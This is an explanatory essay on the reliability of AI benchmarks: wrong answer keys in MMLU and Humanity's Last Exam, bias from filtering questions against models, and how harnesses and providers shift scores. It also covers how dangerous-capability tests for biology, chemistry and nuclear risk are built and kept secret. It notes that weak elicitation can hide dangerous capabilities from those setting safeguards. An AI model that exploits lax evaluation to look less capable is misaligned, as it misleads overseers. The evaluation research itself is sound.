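Wrong answer keys do less damage when scores are well below 100%. Two models that know 80% and 60% of the answers to a set of short-answer questions would score 73.6% and 55.2% if 8% of the keys were wrong and neither model ever matched a wrong key. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 18.4, but the order stays the same. This assumes the errors are spread evenly across subjects. If most of them are in chemistry, the model that is best at chemistry loses the most.

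If the answer key for a four-option question is wrong, random guessing will still match it about a quarter of the time, but a model that picks the right answer will always be marked wrong. Evaluators can therefore find likely errors in the key by looking for questions on which weaker models outscore stronger ones.

The answer key has to be more accurate as models improve. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five best models averaged 96% to 98% on single attempts at the 544 everyday prompts in Google DeepMind's benchmark. Eleven wrong answers in the key would be enough to explain why a model scored 98% rather than 100%.

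### The audit of MMLU

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects to find out how common errors were. The experts checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one answer was right, and whether the answer key gave that answer. They traced questions to their original sources where they could. The resulting 5,700 labelled questions are called MMLU-Redux.

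More than 9% of the sampled questions had errors. After adjusting for subject size, Gema and colleagues estimated the rate for all of MMLU at 6.49%. Error rates varied widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had errors, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct. The rate was above 20% in both logical fallacies and college chemistry. Three annotators compared judgements on five of the worst subjects, and their chance-corrected agreement on whether a question had an error ranged from 0.64 to 1.0.

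A perfect model would score about 93.5% on MMLU if it lost a mark on every faulty question. The true ceiling is probably a little higher, because some of the faulty questions are only unclear and still have a usable answer key. Either way, the models that scored 88% in mid-2024 were much closer to the ceiling than they appeared.

The audit also found that removing faulty questions changed the order of the models, but the evidence for the new rankings is much weaker than the strong evidence for the error rate. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to joint first in virology, but only 43 virology questions were left, and the best and worst of the ten models compared were about three questions apart. Faulty questions can't explain why GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43% in human sexuality, because more than four-fifths of the questions would have to have been faulty. The original scores came from a different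 organisation's leaderboard, so a difference in how the two groups ran or marked the model is a more likely cause.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025 FutureHouse, the non-profit research organisation behind LAB-Bench, published a check of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used its own AI agent to search the scientific literature, and it also used independent experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed work directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

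One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is predicted to be a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and doesn't appear in published lists of the Earth's noble gases. It blamed the rule that leading models had to fail each question, which it thought had encouraged "gotcha" questions.

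HLE's makers, Phan and colleagues, replied with their own audits, reporting that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the exam. On a subset covering biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%. It rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, which they said was close to FutureHouse's approach. They argued that this much disagreement is normal for expert-level tests, since doctors, for example, often disagree about complex cases. They also started HLE-Rolling, a version they update in response to feedback.

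The reply explains most of the gap between 18% and 29%, but it doesn't make the scores reliable. HLE's rules required each question to have an unambiguous answer that was easy to verify. If experts dispute the official answer, a model can lose the mark for a defensible response, whether one calls that an error or a disagreement.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written reasoning, and several models tried each question eight times. In-house experts then weighed this evidence and confirmed 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked fixable, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs, and in-house experts chose or combined the final versions, which added another 1,143 questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, mostly because settling them would require further assumptions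 or rarer expertise.

It would be wrong to conclude that only 668 of HLE's questions were usable for scoring. Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the written reasoning, which doesn't affect the mark. The published scores give a better idea of how many repairs mattered:

| Model | Original HLE | Revised HLE | Repaired items, before | Repaired items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
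| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns cover only text questions whose wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2 gained about 38 points on those and 10 points overall, which implies that they make up roughly 26% of the text questions (10 / 38). The other models' gains imply a similar share. The repairs barely changed the order of the models, only separating two that had been tied. HLE's original scores were poor estimates of the models' knowledge, but a reasonable guide to how these seven ranked.

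### Keeping only what models get wrong

HLE kept only questions that current models missed. This is a quick way to make a hard test, but it has three side effects.

Deleting every question a model answers correctly pushes its score on the remaining questions towards zero, however much it knows. It then scores above zero only because it may guess differently next time, or because the filtering rule allows an occasional correct answer. Scores on HLE at launch therefore reflect the filter as well as the models' ability. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 about 8%.

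It also favours items with wrong keys. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 short-answer drafts have a wrong key, and that the filter model knows 70% of the answers. Of the 950 sound drafts, it misses 30%, so 285 survive. All 50 drafts with a wrong key survive, because the model's answer doesn't match the key whether it knows the subject or not. The benchmark now has 335 items, and 50 of them, or 15%, have a wrong key. The error rate has tripled. In general, if *e* is the share of drafts with a wrong key and *m* is the share of sound drafts that the model misses:

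share of wrong keys after filtering = *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*) × *m*)

If a better filter model answers only 10% of the sound drafts incorrectly, 95 of them remain alongside the 50 bad ones, and the share of wrong keys rises to 34%. So this method needs more careful review as models improve.

The repaired HLE questions fit this explanation. All seven models did better on them than on the revised exam as a whole, most by 3 to 14 points. Many of these questions were probably fairly ordinary and got past the filter only because their answer keys were wrong. It is also possible that the repairs were biased towards the models' answers, since Zhai and colleagues used models to help in both stages. Experts made the final decisions, but the data can't rule this out.

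The third effect is that filtering puts the filter models at an unfair disadvantage. Two models might each know 70% of the answers but miss different questions. If the builder removes the questions that one of them answers correctly, that model will score close to zero, while the other could still score 70%. Real models tend to miss many of the same questions, which narrows the gap but doesn't make the comparison fair. A builder can at least name the filter models and leave them out of any ranking.

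The same bias exaggerates early progress, because it lowers the scores of the models used to filter the questions but not those of new models. HLE's top score rose from about 8% at launch to 48.4% in February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). In September 2026 HLE's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2%. Models have clearly improved a great deal, but some of the early rise came from testing models that had not been used as filters, and the Diamond score comes from a different set of questions.

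GPQA avoided much of this by using people from other fields to judge difficulty and requiring experts to agree on the answers in its strictest subset. In Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues instead chose prompts that are simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. Most people can check the answers themselves. Keeping only the questions that models get wrong has a further drawback for a misuse benchmark, because it removes the basic questions that a low-skill attacker would be most likely to ask.

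### Cheap checks, in order

The cheapest check for a multiple-choice set is to give several models the four options without the question and see which items they still get right. If four models guessed independently, all four would be right on one item in 256, or about two items in a set of 500. If they are all right on 40, the wrong options probably make the right one easy to spot, perhaps because it is longer or more precise. The writer can then rewrite the options before an expert spends time on the item. Chandak and colleagues' small model needed special training to exploit the options fully, so models without that training will miss some of the weak items.

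Next, the team can look for items that strong models miss and weak ones get right. It can run about ten models of different abilities, rank them by total score and compare the top five with the bottom five on each item. If all of the top five and two of the bottom five get an item right, the pattern is normal. If none of the top five and three of the bottom five get it right, the answer key may well be wrong. An error in the key is even more likely if the strong models all give the same answer. At the $100 per run assumed earlier, running ten models would cost $1,000, and the team will probably want those scores anyway.

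A model's stated confidence can also help decide which questions to check first. Zhai and colleagues measured the gap between models' stated confidence and their actual accuracy, where 0 is best. On the HLE questions that were repaired, GPT-5.2's gap fell from 63 to 28 after the questions and answer keys were corrected. The model had often been confident but marked wrong because of a fault in the benchmark. Questions that a strong model misses with high confidence should therefore be among the first checked.

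None of this proves that a key is wrong, because strong models can share a misconception or all get a good trick question wrong. Gema and colleagues found it difficult to fix MMLU automatically, even with labelled examples of its errors. The team should send disputed items to a second expert, who solves each one before seeing the key or the models' answers. The item stays if the expert agrees with the key. Otherwise, the expert and the writer can compare their reasoning and correct the item, or drop it if they can't agree.

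For the illustrative set of 500 accepted items, suppose the automatic checks flag 60. Having the second expert review these, at half an hour each, costs $3,000. Checking 50 random unflagged items the same way would cost another $2,500. If all 50 are sound, the error rate among the unflagged items is probably below about 6%. The two checks together cost $5,500, or 1.4% of the $400,000 spent on writing. When an answer key changes, the team should give the benchmark a new version number and re-mark the stored answers of earlier models, so that old and new scores stay comparable.

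## Writing questions that need specialist or classified knowledge

Evaluators can't easily write some of the most useful questions about weapons, because few people know the answers, publishing them could help an attacker, and some are secret by law. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance for developers, warns that information about chemical and biological weapons may be "closely guarded" and that a developer may have no access to experts who can assess the risk.

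Evaluators have four main ways to handle questions that need specialist or classified knowledge. They can ask safer proxy questions, collect unpublished know-how from specialists, keep sensitive questions in a private set, or leave the work to a government that can handle secrets.

### Why nuclear questions are the extreme case

Much of the science behind biological and chemical weapons also has peaceful uses and appears in ordinary journals, so people who write questions about it mostly have to judge for themselves what is too dangerous to publish. For nuclear weapons, US law already restricts much of this information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which the 1954 Act kept with a revised definition. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium),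 and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it.

US nuclear information that meets the Atomic Energy Act of 1954's definition of Restricted Data is restricted from the moment it exists, a principle lawyers call "born secret". Other US government information becomes classified when an authorised official decides to classify it. In principle, a physicist who worked out a good exam question using only open textbooks could create Restricted Data. Lawyers dispute how far this principle binds private citizens, but the risk probably deters most universities and charities from publishing a nuclear benchmark.

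US Department of Energy policy bars people with security clearance from confirming or denying classified information that has appeared in public, because confirming it would show readers which of several published claims to believe. A multiple-choice question with an official answer does the same thing. So a nuclear answer key can be published only by people who lack the clearance to check it.

Classified questions also make a test harder to run, because sending them to a model on a developer's ordinary servers would disclose them. Somebody has to install the model on a secure computer first.

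Public work on misuse tests has largely avoided nuclear weapons. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the best-known public set of questions on hazardous knowledge, has no nuclear section. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidance includes nuclear weapons in its scope, but its detailed appendices cover only chemical and biological misuse and cyber misuse.

### Proxy questions and WMDP

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, looked for questions whose answers are a precursor, a neighbour or a component of hazardous knowledge. Similarly, a restaurant chain could test whether a rival can make its secret sauce, without publishing the recipe, by asking how to make the stock that the sauce starts from (a precursor), how to make a similar sauce found in any cookbook (a neighbour), or what the thickener does (a component). A rival that failed all three questions probably couldn't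 make the sauce, but one that passed might still not know the recipe.

WMDP uses questions about published research on making existing pathogens more dangerous as a precursor to knowledge about developing new ones. Some of its chemistry questions cover neighbouring topics, close to the boundary of especially sensitive material. The cybersecurity questions cover components of an attack, and favour those with mainly offensive uses so that the benchmark doesn't penalise a model for knowing how to defend a network.

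Academics and technical consultants first described how an attacker might proceed in each field, then wrote four-option questions about what that person would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each question. The filtering for dangerous content had three stages:

1. Experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it immediately.
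2. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Cybersecurity skipped this stage, because most of the concerns were about the other two subjects.
3. Outside lawyers helped to assess whether publication would comply with US export controls, which restrict the release of some technical information as well as the sale of goods.

The WMDP team removed 122 sensitive biology questions, which would have made up about 7% of the biology set. It also left out some areas of biology and covered the last stage of a biological attack mainly through historical cases. A model could therefore score well on WMDP without being tested on the knowledge that most worried the team.

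The benchmark shrank again between its first release and its formal publication. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, give the sizes of the biology and chemistry sections, which leaves 1,987 questions for cybersecurity:

| Subject | March 2024 version | Published version |
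|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 |

More than half of the published questions are about cybersecurity, so a single average would mostly reflect that subject. Developers usually report a separate score for each section, which is more sensible.

### Does the proxy track the real thing?

Li and colleagues kept the 122 removed questions as a private check. They tested two open models before and after unlearning, which is training meant to remove a body of knowledge from a model. Unlearning cut the models' scores on the public biology questions from 65.5% and 76.3% to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Each model scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially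 hazardous knowledge.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Two models, each tested twice, give only four points of comparison, and a score of 70% on 122 questions has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The private questions were also written through the same process as the public ones. The unlearning sharply lowered scores on the ordinary virology questions in MMLU, so it would probably have lowered scores on almost any virology test. The experiment supports the narrower claim that scores on the public questions track scores on slightly more sensitive questions of the same kind. It can't show that they track practical skill or secret knowledge, because the 122 questions didn't test either.

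Ho and Berg think that many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz more than a real task. They suggest this may be because Li and colleagues designed the benchmark partly to test unlearning. Li and colleagues say that a low-skilled person could find much of the material behind one group of biology questions through routine online searches. This makes those questions safer to publish but less informative about how much a model helps beyond what a search engine provides.

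WMDP's great advantage is its low price. It cost over $200,000 to develop, or about $48 for each of the original 4,157 questions, and anyone can download, inspect and run it.

### Unpublished know-how from specialists

A lot of laboratory knowledge is missing from the internet because nobody has written it down. An experienced researcher can often see from a photograph that a cell culture is unhealthy, or guess why an experiment failed, without being able to cite a paper that explains it. SecureBio, a Boston non-profit that works on biological threats, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure this tacit knowledge with written questions.

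VCT had 322 questions when SecureBio used it to assess a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The questions cover practical laboratory work such as isolating viruses, growing cells and troubleshooting experiments. SecureBio chose methods with both peaceful and harmful uses but excluded openly hazardous material. VCT is therefore still partly a proxy for the ability to assist misuse, though a much closer one than a quiz about published facts.

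It is difficult to find people to write questions that need specialist knowledge. SecureBio's guide for contributors to a test of practical laboratory knowledge requires at least a year of graduate-level laboratory research. Contributors must write questions that a web search won't answer and that even a trained biologist from another field couldn't easily answer by reading the literature. They may not use language models to draft the questions, partly to keep the material out of training data. SecureBio pays for each completed question and offers $200 for introducing a specialist who writes at least five good ones, which suggests that recruitment is a large part of the work.

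At the $800 per accepted item assumed earlier, 322 questions would cost about $258,000. WMDP cost roughly the same but has more than ten times as many questions. Virologists may well charge more than the assumed rate.

### Why experts score only 22%

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT, according to Ho and Berg, even though they answered only questions in their own areas of expertise. The marking rule probably explains much of this low score. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open model and its results on SecureBio's tests, explains that each question presents four to ten statements. A model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, with no partial credit.

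Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each one correctly 78% of the time. If the six judgements are independent, the chance of getting the whole question right is:

0.78⁶ ≈ 0.225, or 22.5%

So an expert who is right about nearly four statements in five could still score close to the real baseline. The rule also makes lucky guesses rare, since someone who flipped a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

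The baseline is also demanding because each expert answered a selection of questions that suited their background, while a model has to answer every question. A model that scores above 22.1% on the whole test has done better than the average specialist did in their own area.

### Moving closer to the hazard

SecureBio later built the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), a non-public benchmark (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*). It uses VCT's format but focuses on pathogens that an expert panel considered especially worrying for misuse. The July 2026 release has 100 text-only questions. A score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists, who again answered questions matched to their expertise.

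Questions about pathogens of concern make the test more relevant than questions about general virology, but many models refuse to answer them. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of HPCT questions and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. A model that could answer 65% of the questions correctly but refused 35% at random would score about 42% if refusals counted as wrong answers. SecureBio reports scores corrected for refusals, while Reflection AI counts any response that doesn't match the key as wrong. Neither method is fully satisfactory, because a model may refuse the questions it would find hardest or easiest.

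SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and Reflection AI's model, Beam, scored 52%. These matching scores don't show that the two models know equal amounts of virology, because the models answered different sets of questions. GPT-5.5 took the full test of 322 questions, including those with images, while Beam took only the 107 text questions in a revised version. Experts scored 21.1% on those 107 questions.

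Both models also scored far above the expert baselines on HPCT, with GPT-5.5 at 64.7% and Beam at 61%. Even a perfect score on a written test would not measure physical skill.

### Private sets held by developers and contractors

A developer can write its own questions and keep them inside the company. This lets it ask about more sensitive material and match the test to the threats it has in mind. OpenAI, for instance, used an unpublished test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting to evaluate o3 and o4-mini.

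In June 2025, Ho and Berg examined the biological tests of eight developers. Anthropic had reported ten tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any. Readers rarely knew how one developer's model performed on another developer's test, apart from results on public benchmarks that no longer separated the best models. A careful developer could therefore look worse than a careless one because it had tested more and published the results.

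Questions can stay private and scores can still be comparable, as long as one organisation runs the test on all the models or enforces the same version and settings. An outside contractor can do this by giving the same private questions to every developer's models. SecureBio says its public dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years. Reflection AI also ran SecureBio's tests on Beam and 12 other open models under common conditions.

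Contractors have their own conflicts of interest. SecureBio's guide for question writers emphasises keeping the questions away from model developers. By the end of 2025, according to Mueller and Donoughe, SecureBio had licensed evaluations to several leading developers and carried out other projects with them. Licensing gets the tests used in real decisions, but more people may handle the questions, and the tester depends partly on income from the companies it tests. This is still better than a developer testing its own models without outside scrutiny.

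### Tests inside government

Governments can employ people who know classified information and give them secure computers to work on. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that succeeded the U.S. AI Safety Institute, assesses models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Agreements give CAISI access to models before and after release and let it share results confidentially with developers (NIST, 2026). CAISI also leads a taskforce called TRAINS, whose members include the National Security Agency and the departments responsible for energy, defence and homeland security.

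CAISI's agreements with SecureBio, the research organisation RAND, Scale AI and others include access to private benchmarks. A government evaluator can therefore use a contractor's questions for most of a subject and have its own specialists write questions only for the parts that no one else can cover.

A different agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), tests AI models for nuclear risks. It is part of the Department of Energy and maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile. It has worked with Anthropic since 2024, and its specialists have probed Claude models in a secure setting. NNSA gives Anthropic high-level results and guidance, which the company doesn't publish in detail. Public accounts describe this work as red teaming, so it isn't clear whether NNSA uses a fixed set of questions.

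The partnership has also used secret knowledge without sharing secret questions. NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that separate worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's engineers, and the company used the list to build a filter. The list helps with safeguards, but it can't replace an answer key because it identifies dangerous subjects without showing whether a model's answers about them are right.

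The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published results for five leading models in May 2024. It had tested them on more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology, and reported that models answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. It used code names for the models, so readers could learn something about the state of the technology but couldn't hold any particular developer to account. Ho and Berg also point out that outside evaluations like this one are less frequent than developers' own tests, and that outsiders may not get access to a model before its release.

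### Comparing the four

The four approaches overlap, since HPCT, for example, consists of specialists' know-how in a contractor's private set. The table compares typical cases:

| | Public proxies | Specialists' know-how | Developer's private set | Government set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, about $50 a question for WMDP | High, because suitable experts are rare | High, and each developer pays separately | Probably highest, with cleared staff and secure computers |
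| Realism | Low | Good for practical problems on paper | Possibly good, but hard for outsiders to judge | Potentially best where the key facts are secret |
| Harm from a leak | Small, since the questions are already public | Moderate, and greater for pathogens of concern | Possibly serious | Possibly very serious |
| Who can check the items | Anyone | The holder, its reviewers and perhaps licensees | The developer and its contractors | Officials with clearance |
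| Comparable across developers | Yes, with the same version and settings | Yes, if the holder controls how people run it | Rarely | Yes for officials, but often not for the public |

A public proxy is good enough for a quick check during development, when a low score can show that a model probably lacks much of the relevant knowledge. For comparing developers in biology, a contractor's private test of practical know-how seems the best of the four, because it covers problems that matter in a laboratory and an outside body can mark every developer's results the same way.

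Government question sets make most sense for nuclear weapons and for the few questions in other fields whose answers are secret. Using them for everything would take scarce specialists away from the questions nobody else can write, and would hide results that the public could safely see.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The case for secrecy is strongest for the questions and answers themselves, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous answer once it is online. Even a list of tasks without answers can help an attacker, which is why Ackerman and colleagues restricted theirs. Keeping the questions and answers private also helps keep them out of training data.

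Outsiders can't find the mistakes in a private test. When Gema and colleagues checked MMLU, they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they sampled, and FutureHouse could challenge the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read them. A private virology test with an equally bad answer key could influence decisions about safeguards for years, and the few people able to discover the problem would mostly be those who wrote the test or paid for it.

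Developers also have an incentive to test too little or report too little because, as Ho and Berg argue, a company that finds a dangerous capability may have to accept extra safeguards and delays. This doesn't mean that any particular company has done so, but it makes a company's own assurances weak evidence, even when it has good reasons for withholding the questions.

Some details that developers withhold would not help an attacker. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's uplift study for Claude Opus 4. The company set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the performance of people with only the internet, whose baseline was 25%. That puts the threshold at 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%. The published account didn't give the range of possible scores, although doing so would have revealed nothing about biology.

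The same applies to elicitation, meaning the effort that evaluators put into prompts, tools and settings to get the best performance from a model. A low score is much less reassuring after one quick attempt than after weeks of trying. A developer can usually say how many attempts it made, what kinds of tools the model had and whether safeguards were on, without publishing any prompts. It can also say who marked the answers, whether they worked for the company, how often they agreed and how many questions the model refused.

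Marking criteria are harder to share, because a detailed list of what a good answer contains is almost the answer itself. In a small uplift trial for Beam, Reflection AI's contractor left several key items out of the marking rubric so that the rubric wouldn't itself be dangerous. This was a sensible precaution, but participants could earn no credit for the missing items, so secrecy changed what the trial measured as well as what outsiders could see.

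Independent checks could reduce how much readers have to take on trust. A developer could have two outside experts each answer the same 50 randomly chosen questions from its private set under a confidentiality agreement, then publish how often they agreed with the answer key. At half an hour per question and $100 an hour, the experts' time would cost $5,000. For a classified set, the experts would need clearance, but the agreement rate could often be made public.

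A government could also repeat Li and colleagues' comparison on a much larger scale, testing twenty or thirty models on a classified set and a public proxy and publishing how closely the two sets of scores match. Stronger models would probably do better on both, so the useful comparison would be between models of similar general ability. If those with higher proxy scores also did better on the classified questions, developers would have good reason to keep using the proxy. If they didn't, the proxy would mostly be measuring general ability, which cheaper tests already measure.

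## Running the test so that models can be compared

Whether its questions are public or secret, a benchmark fixes only part of the test. Someone still has to decide what instructions to put around each question, how long the model may think and whose computers it will run on. Two evaluators who make these decisions differently can get very different scores from the same model on the same questions. Eight settings matter most:

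| Setting | What it is |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | The instructions that go with each item |
| Temperature | A number that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words |
| Thinking budget | How much reasoning the model may do before it answers, often a level such as low or high |
| Tools | What the model can use, such as web search or a code runner |
| Harness | The software that presents the items, supplies any tools and collects the answers |
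| Service provider | The company whose computers run the model |
| Number of attempts | How many tries the model gets at each item, and how they combine into one mark |
| Marking model | The language model that judges open answers, if there is one |

To compare two models, an evaluator has to hold these constant or report how they differed.

### How much the settings matter

Prompt wording matters less than one might expect on simple question sets. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four common programs for running GPQA-Diamond. All four send the same 198 questions and options, but their instructions differ and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, and the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 questions. The difference was not statistically significant, and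 scores varied about as much between runs with the same set-up. Even a temperature of zero doesn't make the answers fully repeatable.

The harness matters much more when a model works as an agent. It determines which tools the agent has and what instructions come with them, so a model can fail because its file editor is hard to use. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix 500 real software bugs, Epoch AI found that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15.

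For open models, which any company can download and run, the choice of provider can make an even larger difference. Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on the same models through different providers and kept everything else the same. One model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% through the best of 15 providers and below 40% through the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

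Much of that gap comes from how providers serve the model rather than from what the model knows. Some providers returned blank or cut-off replies, allowed shorter answers than they advertised, or rejected requests that arrived too quickly. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. A model that can answer 80% of the questions scores 40% if it returns nothing for half of them. Epoch AI normally clears such errors before it publishes a score, so the figures show what could happen to an evaluator who doesn't. Testing a model in its first week is also risky, since providers ran the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models.

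The interface used to connect to the provider can also affect a model's score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Computing resources are another hidden setting in agent tests. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances of computing resources and changed nothing else. The success rate rose with the allowance, mainly because fewer attempts ended in a technical failure.

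The same model can get different scores depending on how many attempts it is allowed and how they are scored. Suppose a model gets an item right on 30% of independent attempts. Its average score on that item is 30%. Under pass@5, which gives credit if any of five attempts succeeds, its chance of getting credit is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the rule requires at least three successes out of five, the chance is only 16%. Pass@5 makes sense when the user can recognise a right answer, for example by running a piece of code. It is misleading when the user can't tell which of the five answers is right.

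Developers also change their methods from one release to the next. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks, with a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials. A chart of these scores over time would reflect changes in the test as well as progress in the models. OpenAI ran only 477 of the tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of technical problems. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

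### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

The extreme case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the day the model launched. In this interactive test, the model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. Its score therefore depends heavily on what it can remember from earlier turns.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran Astra in two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories.

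| Thinking budget | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different thinking budgets as well as different harnesses. At the high setting, where Astra got its 99.9%, it scored 54.8% with the Standard harness, so the harness alone accounts for a gap of 45 points. Astra did better with the memory features on and no thinking budget than with the maximum budget and no memory features. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

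Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had also made this mistaken comparison. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

A harness is unlikely to make this much difference to an ordinary exam, where each question takes one reply and doesn't depend on earlier questions.

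### The same conditions or the best conditions

Evaluators have to choose between testing every model under identical conditions and giving each model the conditions that suit it best. OpenAI argued for the second approach two months before Astra's launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of long histories. With OpenAI's own memory features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that a test without these features underestimates what customers get, because it trains its models to work with them and uses them in its products.

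That is a good argument, though OpenAI benefits from higher scores. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark and makes models hard to compare. But identical conditions aren't perfectly neutral either, because a plain interface may suit one developer's models better than another's.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates how evaluators mark answers from how they obtain them. Evaluators should always use the same criteria, rubric and marker for every model. Prompts and settings depend on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know how models respond to a particular prompt should send that prompt to all of them. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, a prompt that works badly on one model is a poor measure of that model's ability.

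An evaluator can easily break the rule on marking by accident, for instance by switching to a newer marking model when a company withdraws the old one. Epoch AI says the choice of marking model can noticeably affect scores, although Lin found almost no effect on exam questions with official answers. It is safest to keep the old responses and have the new model mark them again.

Evaluators should probably test models both under identical prompts and harnesses and under the best ones found for each model, and label the results clearly, as ARC Prize now does. An evaluator who can run only one kind of test should use identical conditions to rank models and the best conditions to look for dangerous capabilities. When searching for the best conditions, evaluators should give each model about the same number of staff hours and prompt versions, because if one model gets a month of attention and another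 gets an afternoon, the scores partly measure the evaluators' effort.

### Why misuse tests need strong elicitation

A low score doesn't show that a model lacks an ability if the testers made little effort to draw it out, yet a developer may use that score to justify weaker safeguards. An attacker who gets a useless answer can reword the question, try again and copy methods that worked for other people.

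Outsiders can also get better results from a model after its release. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but according to TNW it cleared all the levels in a harness that Nvidia built. Clearing every level doesn't guarantee a perfect score, which also depends on using few moves, but a developer who relied on the 30.2% would have badly underestimated what the model could do in someone else's harness.

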